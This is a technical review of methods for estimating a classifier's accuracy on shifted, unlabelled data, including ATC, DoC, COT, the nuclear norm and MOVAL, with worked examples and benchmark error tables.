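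With so few images, ATC's estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Any threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.80 leaves exactly two validation images below it, but a threshold of 0.61 would give an estimate of 70%, and 0.80 would give 40%. With thousands of validation images, the gaps between neighbouring confidences are usually tiny, so the choice hardly matters.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of DoC that uses regression. The developer adds several kinds of synthetic noise to the training images, measures accuracy and mean confidence on each altered set, and fits a regression that predicts accuracy from the change in confidence. If accuracy on the altered sets fell by 1.5 points for every point that mean confidence fell, the estimate in the example would be about 59%. The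 altered images keep their original labels, so this needs no new labelling.

However, the fitted relation may not hold for other kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues tested this on LIVING-17, a task with 17 broad classes of living things. They fitted the regression on shifted images of the subtypes the classifier had seen in training, then applied it to subtypes that were new to the classifier. The regression reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without a regression.

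### Temperature scaling and other confidence scores

A developer can apply temperature scaling before using any of these estimators. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) choose the temperature that makes mean confidence equal accuracy on the validation set, rather than the one that best fits the validation labels.

With that choice, average confidence and DoC both match the true accuracy on the validation images, but they can still differ on the target. DoC lowers every confidence by the same amount, while temperature scaling changes some confidences more than others. With *T* = 2, logits of 8, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.954 instead of 0.999, a drop of 4.5 points. For the earlier example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the drop is 21.5 points. If the shift makes images like the second example more common, temperature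 scaling lowers the estimate more than DoC does.

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the images by confidence, so it has no effect on ATC's estimate. With more classes, it can change both the order and the estimate. Suppose that for one image in a ten-class task, the top logit is 3.5 and the other nine are 0. For a second image, the top logit is 3, another is 2 and the other eight are −5. The first image's confidence is 0.786 and the second's is 0.730. Scaling with *T* = 2 reverses their order, lowering the first image's confidence to 0.390 and the second's to 0.570, because the nine classes with logit 0 gain more probability in total than the single class with logit 2.

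ATC also works with scores other than the highest probability. Garg and colleagues tried negative entropy, which takes all the class probabilities *p*ₖ into account:

*s*(*x*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Negative entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. An image with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 scores −0.67, while one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores −0.95. Both have a confidence of 0.6, but the first counts as more certain by negative entropy. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

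### When ATC's threshold carries over

ATC does not need to be right about individual images. It makes two kinds of mistake: counting wrong predictions as right because their confidence is above the threshold, and counting right predictions as wrong because their confidence is below it. The error in the estimate is the difference between the two:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = P_T(wrong, above *t*) − P_T(right, below *t*)

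Choosing the threshold on source data makes the two shares equal on that data, and the estimate is correct on the target if they are equal there too. In the ten-image example, suppose the classifier is wrong on two of the five target images above 0.70 and right on one of the five below. The true accuracy is then 40%, so the estimate of 50% is 10 points too high.

Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds in one simple two-class setting. Each input has a reliable feature that always determines the class and a spurious feature that usually matches the class in the source data. A linear classifier that uses both features and gives the spurious one positive weight makes errors only in the minority group, where that feature points to the wrong class. The proportion of minority inputs may differ between the source and target data, but the distribution of inputs within each group stays the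 same.

Suppose the classifier gets every majority input right with confidence above the threshold, and its predictions on every 100 minority inputs divide as follows.

| Minority inputs | Confidence above threshold | Confidence below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 |

The classifier gets 40 of the 100 minority inputs wrong, and 40 are below the threshold. If 10% of source inputs belong to the minority, the true error and ATC's estimate are both 4%. If the minority share rises to 50% in the target, both rise to 20%, so the estimate stays correct even though accuracy has fallen by 16 percentage points.

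The proof fails if the inputs within a group change. Garg and colleagues show that ATC can overestimate accuracy when the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the target, so that its clearest examples disappear. Suppose the target contains only the table's minority inputs, without the 40 that are classified correctly above the threshold and 10 of the 20 that are classified correctly below it. The classifier gets 40 of the remaining 50 inputs wrong, so its true accuracy is 20%, but 20 of the 50 are above the threshold, so ATC's estimate is 40%.

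Sampling error also matters, and it depends on how many minority inputs the validation data contains. With 5,000 validation inputs, 500 of them in the minority, Garg and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

### ATC's original experiments

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 95 corrupted test sets each, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The natural shifts included newly collected photographs, sketches, satellite images from later years and various regions, cell images from other laboratory batches, and product reviews by new customers. They also used BREEDS, a group of tasks built from ImageNet in which the target data can contain subtypes missing from the training data. For example, a classifier might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and be tested on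 others.

The ATC paper compares ATC with average confidence, simple DoC, importance weighting over ten bands of confidence, and a method based on how often two separately trained networks agree. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points after temperature scaling, with negative entropy as ATC's score. The image network was DenseNet121, except on MNIST, where it was a small fully connected network.

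| Source data and shift | Average confidence | DoC | Two-network agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, other digit collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images, later years and various regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
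| Cell images, other batches | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| LIVING-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row. Garg and colleagues claim that it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but the error of the best competitor in each row ranged from 1.1 times ATC's on cell images to about 7 times on the natural ImageNet shifts. They also claim that ATC was more than twice as accurate as two-network agreement on CIFAR, but in the CIFAR-10 figures here, the error of two-network agreement was only about 1.7 times ATC's.

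Accuracy was much harder to predict on new subtypes than on corrupted images or new photographs of familiar subtypes. On LIVING-17, every method's estimation error more than doubled when the subtypes changed. On NONLIVING-26, another BREEDS task, ATC's error was 10.3 points for familiar subtypes and 18.3 for new ones. A clear image of a new dog breed can have features that mislead the classifier, so its confidence may fall less than its accuracy.

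Temperature scaling reduced most of the errors. On the natural ImageNet shifts, for example, the error of average confidence fell from 18.1 to 6.0 points. But on ImageNet corruptions, ATC's error rose from 2.6 to 4.9 points when the score was negative entropy, and fell from 3.3 to 2.5 when the score was the highest probability. No version of ATC was best in every test.

These results made ATC a common baseline, but they cover only the networks and target sets available in 2022. CIFAR-10-Warehouse and ODP-Bench have since tested confidence-based estimators on larger collections of shifts and models.

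### When plain average confidence is enough

Kivimäki and colleagues argue that researchers have dismissed average confidence too quickly. They prove that, for a classifier calibrated on the target, average confidence is right on average and converges to the true accuracy as the target set grows. In their experiments, which focused on covariate shift, average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases when calibration roughly held, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case. Two of the four researchers work at NannyML, which makes software for monitoring deployed models.

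Calibration on the target also gives average confidence a margin of error. If an image has confidence 0.97, the prediction is like a biased coin with a 97% chance of being correct. The number of correct predictions in a set is the sum of such coin tosses, each with its own probability, and its variance is

Σᵢ *c*(*x*ᵢ) × (1 − *c*(*x*ᵢ))

provided that the predictions are independent. For the ten target images the variance is 1.75, so the standard deviation is 1.32 images, or 13.2 points of accuracy. With 1,000 images and the same mix of confidences, it would be 1.3 points. This margin covers only the luck of the sample. If the classifier is overconfident on the target, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true accuracy.

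A monitoring system may need an estimate after only a few hundred predictions. Kivimäki and colleagues criticise earlier papers, including the one that introduced ATC, for testing only on sets of thousands of images. A method with a low average error on such sets might give estimates that fluctuate too much on smaller batches to show whether performance had changed.

Kivimäki and colleagues also question whether the earlier papers compared average confidence fairly with ATC. Those papers used temperature scaling but did not report how well calibrated the resulting confidences were on either the source or the shifted data. If calibration was poor, the tests put average confidence at a disadvantage. Kivimäki and colleagues found that in many cases the errors of average confidence and related estimators rose almost linearly with calibration error.

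Earlier results on temperature scaling conflict. Guillory and colleagues reported that average confidence worked better without it, while Garg and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped in almost every test. Differences in how the networks were trained may explain part of the conflict. In Guillory and colleagues' results, average confidence matched or beat DoC for networks trained on heavily altered images, and such training is known to improve calibration.

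The 2022 and 2024 findings are therefore compatible. ATC did much better than average confidence for several networks that were poorly calibrated on the target data, but average confidence can do as well when a network is roughly calibrated there. A developer cannot confirm calibration on the target without labels, so average confidence is still not a safe default. The 2024 result does weaken the case for choosing ATC automatically, especially for a network trained to stay calibrated under shift.

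### Confident errors far from the training data

None of these estimators can detect that an image is unfamiliar if the classifier is confident about it. Softmax probabilities measure only how strongly the classifier favours one known class over the others, which it can do even when the training data contained nothing similar to the image.

A classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. Suppose that the difference between a two-class classifier's logits is twice the value of some feature, and that the feature was between −1 and 1 in almost all training images. At a value of 1, the confidence is 0.88. A cartoon with thick outlines might produce a value of 3, which would raise the confidence to 0.998. No training image had such a value, so the classifier may well be wrong, but average confidence, DoC and ATC would all count the cartoon as probably classified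 correctly.

A distance check, a repair dating from 2023, looks for such images in the network's internal features, the numbers that feed its last layer. It works as follows:

1. Compute the features of the training images.
2. For each validation image, find its 25 nearest training images in feature space and average the distances to them.
3. Set a cut-off at the 99th percentile of these averages, so that 99% of validation images are closer than the cut-off.
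4. Compute the same average distance for each target image. Count the prediction as correct only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and its distance is below the cut-off.

In the ten-image example, suppose the target images with confidences of 0.97 and 0.81 lie beyond the distance cut-off. ATC alone counts five images as correct, which gives an estimate of 50%. The distance check removes these two, which lowers the estimate to 30%.

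Some classes form tight clusters in feature space and others are spread out, so a single cut-off can be too lenient for the tight classes and too strict for the spread-out ones. A refined version sets a separate cut-off for each class and applies the predicted class's cut-off. Classes with fewer than 20 validation images use the common cut-off.

The check can only lower an estimate, so it helps when ATC's estimate is too high and adds to the error when it is already too low. It also counts every image beyond the distance cut-off as an error. If a target set consisted entirely of cartoons and all of them lay beyond the cut-off, the estimate would be 0%, even if the classifier recognised most of them. The check also cannot detect confident errors close to the training data, such as those on CelebA's blond men, whose portraits may resemble the training portraits of dark-haired men in most features.

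Li and colleagues plan to add a distance-based version of ATC to MOVAL, their tool for estimating performance without labels. The current version addresses a different weakness, caused by unequal class sizes.

### A separate correction for each class

Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single temperature, DoC correction or ATC threshold can give the right estimate of overall accuracy while both classes remain badly calibrated. That estimate then becomes wrong when the mix of predicted classes changes.

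Suppose a skin classifier produces these figures on 1,000 validation images and on a target set:

| Predicted class | Share of validation | Mean validation confidence | Validation accuracy | Share of target | Mean target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 50% | 0.93 |
| Melanoma | 10% | 0.60 | 70% | 50% | 0.58 |

On the validation set, overall accuracy is 88% and mean confidence is 0.915, so ordinary DoC subtracts 3.5 points from every confidence. Mean confidence on the target data is 0.755, so the estimated accuracy is 72%. Class-specific DoC subtracts 5 points from the confidence of each "benign" prediction and adds 10 points to that of each "melanoma" prediction. The corrected means are 0.88 for "benign" and 0.68 for "melanoma", and the estimated accuracy is 78%.

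Li and colleagues apply the same idea to all three kinds of correction. Every class *j* gets its own temperature *T*ⱼ, confidence difference *d*ⱼ or threshold *t*ⱼ, which they fit on the validation images that the classifier assigns to that class. A target image then uses the value for its predicted class, since nobody knows the true one. For ATC, the condition is

share of images predicted as *j* with confidence above *t*ⱼ = accuracy on images predicted as *j*

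Correcting each class separately does not remove the effect of label shift. In the example of cats and dogs photographed with a crude camera, "cat" predictions were right 75% of the time in the source but 94% in the label-shifted target. A correction fitted for "cat" on the source would have been wrong on the target, even though cats looked the same in both. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case by training on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and keeping only the two rarest classes in the target. Class-specific corrections lowered the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large.

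Rare classes also have few validation images for fitting a correction. Li and colleagues found that about 60 validation images per class gave stable estimates. For rarer classes, they suggest grouping classes with similar numbers of predictions and fitting one correction per group.

MOVAL usually makes its final estimate with an ensemble that averages the calibrated probabilities from three methods. The available scores include confidence, entropy and energy, which is *T* log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/*T*), where the *z*ₖ are the logits. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so energy contains information that softmax discards.

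### Errors on medical images

Li and colleagues tested these methods on skin-lesion images with seven diagnostic classes. They trained and validated the classifier on one collection and estimated its accuracy on seven others from different institutions. The table shows the mean absolute errors, in points, for methods that use the highest probability as the confidence score.

| Method | One correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
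|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, no calibration | 20.8 | – |
| Average confidence with temperature scaling | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| DoC | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| ATC | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| ATC with temperature scaling | 6.9 | 4.7 |

Separate corrections clearly helped ATC and made almost no difference to the other two methods. The ensemble's error was 3.9 points, which is 43% less than the 6.9 points of ordinary ATC with temperature scaling but only about 20% less than the 4.9 points of ordinary ATC with the energy score. These differences are uncertain because there were only seven target sets. Li and colleagues also chose different ensemble members for different tasks and metrics, so a developer who has to choose without target labels may do worse.

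The same researchers extended the methods to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of a scan. Accuracy says little here, because a network that labels an entire brain scan "healthy" may get more than 99% of the pixels right. They therefore estimated the F1 score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. Without labels, calibrated probabilities stand in for the true region:

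estimated F1 = 2 × (sum of *p* over pixels predicted as lesion) / (number of pixels predicted as lesion + sum of *p* over all pixels)

where *p* is the calibrated probability that a pixel belongs to a lesion. Suppose the network marks 100 pixels as lesion with an average probability of 0.8, and the probabilities of the remaining pixels add up to 20. The estimate is then 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 0.8.

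Li and colleagues tested both simulated shifts, such as added noise or changed contrast, and scans from other scanners or hospitals. The table gives average errors in the estimated F1 score, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Scans and shift | Uncalibrated confidence | ATC | Class-specific ATC | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, simulated | 17.8 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Heart, other sites | 15.9 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
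| Prostate, simulated | 12.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Prostate, other sites | 18.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, simulated | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, other scanners | 51.8 | 40.5 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

For heart and prostate scans, the ensemble did at least as well on real changes of site as on simulated shifts. For brain lesions, its error rose from about two points on simulated shifts to more than 25 on real scanners, so testing only on simulated scans would have been misleading. A class-specific version of ATC with temperature scaling and the energy score had a lower error on the real scanners, 16.8 points, but a developer without labels would have had no obvious reason to choose it.

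Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner or imaging protocol, but the brain results show that it can fail even on those. Li and colleagues advise users to check that the labelling rules and the patient population have not changed, and to treat large disagreements between confidence scores as a warning of a more severe shift. In such cases they recommend labelling a small sample of target images, which should be enough to expose an error as large as the one on the brain scans.

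## Estimates from features and from the spread of predictions

The confidence-based methods score each image separately, then average or count the results. If a classifier labels every photograph in a target set "dog" with confidence 0.95, these methods all return a high estimate, even though a real target set is unlikely to contain only dogs. Other methods compute a dataset-level score from the whole target set, such as the distance between its features and the source features, or how evenly the predictions cover the classes. These scores should rise or fall with accuracy, but most are not percentages, so a developer also needs a way to convert them into accuracy estimates.

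### From a distance to a percentage

Deng and Zheng do the conversion with a two-step recipe:

1. Transform held-out source images to make many labelled sample sets. For each set, compute the score and the classifier's true accuracy.
2. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the score, then apply it to the score of the unlabelled target set.

The regression version of DoC works in much the same way, with the change in mean confidence as its score. Deng and Zheng made 3,000 sets from MNIST digits and 1,600 from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. For each set, they replaced the background of every image with a random patch from a COCO photograph, then applied three of six transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness, at random strengths.

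Their score is the Fréchet distance between the source features and the features of the other set. Writing μ for the mean of the features and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how they vary together,

FD = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr( Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½ )

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the source, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 on the target, the distance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25.

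Across the sample sets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. Those sets all came from the same few transformations, so five real collections were a harder test. Deng and Zheng tried a linear regression on the distance alone and a small neural network that also took as input the feature means and a compressed version of the covariances.

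| Target set | True accuracy | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The neural network was within about four points on every set, while the linear regression missed by almost 14 points on both USPS and Caltech. Caltech photographs show prominent objects on simple backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very different from the cluttered scenes in COCO. The Fréchet distance is therefore large, and the regression predicts low accuracy because the distance measures how much the images have changed but not whether the change makes them easier or harder to classify.

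The neural network needed many large sample sets, whereas the linear regression worked with as few as 50. Deng and Zheng also altered the three photograph collections with transformations not used in the sample sets, such as shearing or cutting out part of the image. The neural network had a lower error than the linear regression on all nine altered sets.

The method was tested on only five real collections, and the photographs were a fairly mild test. None of the collections consisted of drawings or cartoons, and the photograph classifier had been pretrained on ImageNet, one of its three target collections. On the photographs, counting the images with confidence above 0.7 gave a lower root mean squared error than the neural network (1.5 points against 3.0). The same threshold failed on the digits, with an error of 18.1 points against 1.5, and raising it to 0.9 increased the error on photographs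 to 7.0. A developer without target labels could not have known that 0.7 was a good choice for photographs. ATC later addressed this problem by fitting the threshold on source data.

### Other ways to score the features

Rotation prediction, which Deng, Gould and Zheng proposed in 2021, replaces the distance with accuracy on a second task. A network learns to classify images and to identify whether an image is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The developer rotates the target images and knows the correct answers, so measuring rotation accuracy requires no labels. A regression then converts rotation accuracy into an estimate of classification accuracy. The network must train on both tasks, so the method does not work for a classifier that the developer cannot retrain. It also suits satellite photographs and some other images poorly. Satellite photographs have no natural upright position,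 so low rotation accuracy may not indicate low classification accuracy.

Bag-of-Prototypes, which Tu and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps more detail than a mean and a covariance. It groups the source features into clusters and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. The developer assigns each target image to its nearest prototype, counts the images per prototype, and compares this histogram with the source histogram. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical histograms and grows as they differ. If two kinds of source image become rare in the target, the histogram shows which two, while the overall mean may barely change.

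The dispersion score, proposed by Xie, Wei and colleagues in 2023, needs no source features. It groups the target images by predicted class and measures how far apart the groups are:

dispersion = log[ Σₖ *n*ₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖² / (*K* − 1) ]

Here *K* is the number of classes, *n*ₖ is the number of images predicted as class *k*, μₖ is the mean of their features and μ is the mean over the whole target set. The score is meant to fall with accuracy because a shift that confuses the classifier should pull the groups closer together. Xie, Wei and colleagues found that the distance between groups tracked accuracy but the tightness of each group did not. Because the formula sums *n*ₖ, duplicating every image raises the score by log 2, so the target set and the sample sets should be the same size. The score can also stay high when the classifier is wrong, for example if drawings of wolves form a distinct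 group that the classifier labels "dog".

### The nuclear norm of the predictions

The softmax outputs for a target set form a prediction matrix, with one row per image and one column per class. Deng and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier should make a confident prediction for each image, and that its predictions together should cover the classes, a property they call dispersity. They point out that under a shift, target images often collect in a few large clusters, so the classifier predicts some classes too often and others hardly at all.

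The nuclear norm measures both properties at once. It is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which describe how much the rows vary in each of several independent directions. If every prediction is certain, with one probability of 1 and the rest 0, the singular values are the square roots of the numbers of predictions in each class:

nuclear norm = Σₖ √*n*ₖ

If 100 fully confident predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, the nuclear norm is 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6, the highest possible value. If all 100 are in one class, it is √100 = 10. Deng and colleagues divide the norm by its maximum, √(min(*n*, *K*) × *n*) for *n* images and *K* classes, so that the score cannot exceed 1.

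| 100 predictions over ten classes | Nuclear norm | Divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, 10 in each class | 31.6 | 1.00 |
| Certain, 20 in each of five classes | 22.4 | 0.71 |
| Confidence 0.707, 10 in each class | 22.4 | 0.71 |
| Certain, all in one class | 10.0 | 0.32 |
| Probability 0.1 for every class in every row | 3.2 | 0.10 |

In the third row of the table, the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes. When the uncertainty is spread this way and the predictions are balanced, the scaled norm equals the confidence. Unbalanced predictions lower the norm below the confidence.

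The second and third rows have the same score but may describe very different situations. Suppose a target set contains only five of the ten classes, in equal numbers, and the classifier gets every image right with certainty. The norm is still 22.4, the same as for a balanced set on which the classifier is only about 71% confident. A regression fitted on balanced sample sets would therefore estimate this perfect classifier's accuracy at well below 100%. Sun and colleagues tested this effect by removing classes from target sets.

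The norm also doesn't change when classes are swapped. If a classifier confidently labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", the columns for cats and dogs swap and the norm stays the same. Like confidence, the norm can indicate accuracy only if the shift that causes errors also disturbs the predictions.

### Matching predictions to expected class frequencies

Confidence optimal transport (COT) uses the same imbalance but returns a percentage directly, so it needs no regression. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on corrupted images. Later that year, *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) added theory, tests on natural shifts and a version with a threshold.

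COT assumes that the classes are about as frequent in the target as in the source. It works as follows:

1. Calibrate the classifier on source data with temperature scaling.
2. Prepare one label per target image, with the same class frequencies as in the source.
3. Assign the labels to the images so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost of giving an image a label is the largest difference between any of its class probabilities and the corresponding entry of the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere.
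4. Take the average cost as the estimated error.

The largest difference is always 1 minus the probability of the assigned label, since no other class's probability can exceed that amount. COT's estimated accuracy is therefore the highest average probability of the assigned labels among all assignments with the required class frequencies. Average confidence is the same calculation without the frequency requirement, so COT's estimate can never be higher.

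For example, suppose that half the source images are cats and half are dogs. A classifier gives four target images cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so it predicts "cat" for all of them. Average confidence is 75%. To match the source proportions, COT assigns "cat" to the first two images and "dog" to the other two, whose dog probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. The estimated accuracy is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 4 = 60%. If two of the four animals are dogs, the true accuracy is 50%, so COT is closer than average confidence.

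Lu and colleagues call the gap between predicted and true class frequencies pseudo-label shift. In the example, the classifier predicts 100% cats where 50% are cats, a shift of 0.5. The classifier's error is always at least as large as this shift. On corrupted CIFAR images, average confidence was less accurate when the shift was larger. Lu and colleagues prove that when the true class frequencies are unchanged, COT's estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift, however badly calibrated the classifier is. In the example, the estimate must therefore be at least 25%, and it is 40%.

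The thresholded version, COTT, sets a threshold on costs as ATC does on confidences. It runs the assignment on validation images and chooses a cost threshold *t* so that the share of images with a cost of at least *t* equals the validation error. It then estimates the target error as the share of target images with a cost of at least *t*. In the example, where the costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 would give an estimated error of 50%, which is correct. Lu and colleagues introduced the threshold because a few very large costs can distort an average.

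The table gives their mean absolute errors in percentage points, with negative entropy as ATC's score.

| Source data and shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
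| ENTITY-30, new subtypes | 27.6 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| NONLIVING-26, new subtypes | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Cell images, other batches | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Online comments, other groups | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COTT was much better than ATC on CIFAR-10 corruptions, but its advantage disappeared on newly collected photographs. COT's error more than doubled from the corruptions to the photographs, while average confidence's error fell. Ranking the methods on corrupted images alone would have exaggerated the benefit of optimal transport. On ImageNet corruptions, part of the gap also comes from the score used for ATC. Its error was 1.6 points when it used the highest probability instead of negative entropy.

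The results on new subtypes are more encouraging, because confidence-based methods did worst on these shifts. On some NONLIVING-26 target sets, ATC estimated an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%. COT and COTT avoided such extreme underestimates, probably because the classifier assigned the unfamiliar subtypes to a few classes and the frequency requirement revealed the imbalance.

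### When the class frequencies change

The BREEDS sets that supply the new subtypes suit COT's assumption, but the online comments do not, because their mix of labels differs between source and target. COTT overestimated the classifier's error on the comments. Its estimates were off by 4.7 points on average, which was worse than plain average confidence.

For example, suppose the source is half cats and half dogs, the target is 80% cats, and the classifier gets every target image right with certainty. COT must still assign "dog" to half the target images, so 30% of them get the wrong label, and each counts as a full error. COT therefore estimates an accuracy of 70%, when the true accuracy is 100%. In the earlier example with five of ten classes missing, it would estimate 50%.

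A small change in class frequencies adds only a small error to the estimate. COT satisfies the triangle inequality, so using the source frequencies instead of the true target frequencies changes the estimate by at most the share of labels that would have to change class. If cats make up 50% of the source and 53% of the target, that is three percentage points. A developer who knows the target's class frequencies from elsewhere, such as sales records, can remove this error by using them to prepare the labels in step 2.

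COT also needs more images than ATC, because it compares whole distributions of predictions. Lu and colleagues found that it worked best with an average of at least ten images per class. It beat ATC with about 1,000 images or more, but did worse with only one or two per class. Very large sets are slow to process, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of images. The later version solves this by averaging over batches of up to 10,000 images, which take about ten seconds each.

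### MaNo and meta-distribution energy

MaNo, which Xie, Odonnat and colleagues proposed in 2024, returns to confidence but changes how logits become probabilities. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the method first checks how far the softmax outputs are from uniform on average. If this divergence is above 5, it keeps the exponential function of the ordinary softmax. Otherwise it replaces exp(*z*) with 1 + *z* + *z*²/2, the start of the exponential's series, and then rescales each row so that it adds up to 1. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the top class gets 0.708 instead of softmax's 0.844. The score for *n* images and *K* classes is

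MaNo = [ (1/(*nK*)) Σᵢ Σₖ *q*ᵢₖ⁴ ]^¼

where *q*ᵢₖ is the rescaled value for image *i* and class *k*. The fourth power gives most of the weight to the largest values. With ten classes, the score ranges from 0.10 when every class has the same value to 0.56 when every prediction is certain. It is 0.56 whether the predictions cover all ten classes or only one, so MaNo does not measure dispersity.

Meta-distribution energy, proposed by Peng and colleagues in 2024, measures how much the classifier's energy varies from image to image. The energy *Z*ᵢ of image *i* is MOVAL's energy score with the sign reversed. The method then applies a softmax across images instead of across classes:

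MDE = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log[ exp(*Z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*Z*ⱼ) ]

The score is lowest, at log *n*, when all *n* images have the same energy, and it rises as the energies spread out. Two images with energies of −8 and −8 give 0.69, while −8 and −4 give 2.02. Adding the same amount to every logit shifts all the energies equally and leaves the score unchanged. Because the minimum depends on *n*, the sample sets used for the regression should be the same size as the target set. Averaging the energies would give a score that depends on their level rather than their spread.

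### Confidence and dispersity compared

In October 2025, Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores of these kinds, all based on a classifier's outputs. One of them, class transport distance, compares the predicted class frequencies with equal frequencies and ignores confidence. The table gives the average R² between score and accuracy, fitted separately for each classifier. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and the 3D corruptions use scene depth to imitate effects such as fog or an out-of-focus camera.

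| Score | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 | ImageNet, corruptions | ImageNet, 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 |
| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.934 |
| Class transport distance | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.875 |
| COT | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 |

The nuclear norm had the highest average of these five on three of the four benchmarks, and its results varied little between classifiers. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet corruptions, its R² was 0.967, while ATC's fell to 0.409. ATC was slightly better on the 3D corruptions. The study tests average energy, citing the same work by Peng and colleagues, rather than meta-distribution energy in the form above. The weak results for average energy (0.711 on ImageNet corruptions, for example) therefore do not show how well the original score works.

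COT and ATC also gain no advantage in R² from returning percentages, because the fitted line corrects any consistent error. Nearly all the target sets are altered photographs, so the table mostly shows how well each score tracks corruption.

The nuclear norm again had the highest average when ranking many classifiers on one target set, with a ρ of 0.883 against 0.848 for COT and 0.760 for ATC. ATC was marginally ahead of the nuclear norm on six variants of ImageNet (0.942 against 0.935), but its ranking was almost uninformative on tissue slides from another hospital, with a ρ of 0.111 against 0.772 for the nuclear norm.

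Deng and colleagues also tested unequal class frequencies by making versions of the corrupted ImageNet sets in which some classes were rarer than others. They compared each score with a line fitted on balanced sets. Average confidence and DoC stayed close to the line at every level of imbalance, while class transport distance did poorly throughout. The nuclear norm and COT were reliable when the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one, but less reliable below that. A developer who expects a very uneven target set therefore has a reason to prefer confidence alone, even though it did worse on balanced data.

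### Whether a fitted line carries over

Any score that is not a percentage must be converted to an accuracy with a fitted line, the second step of Deng and Zheng's recipe. The line must hold for the target set as well as for the sample sets, but the sample sets contain only changes that someone can program. These include blur, but no simple transformation turns a photograph of a horse into a cartoon of one. If cartoons reduce accuracy more than blur does at the same score, a line fitted on blurred images will overestimate accuracy on cartoons, even if it fits the blurred sets closely.

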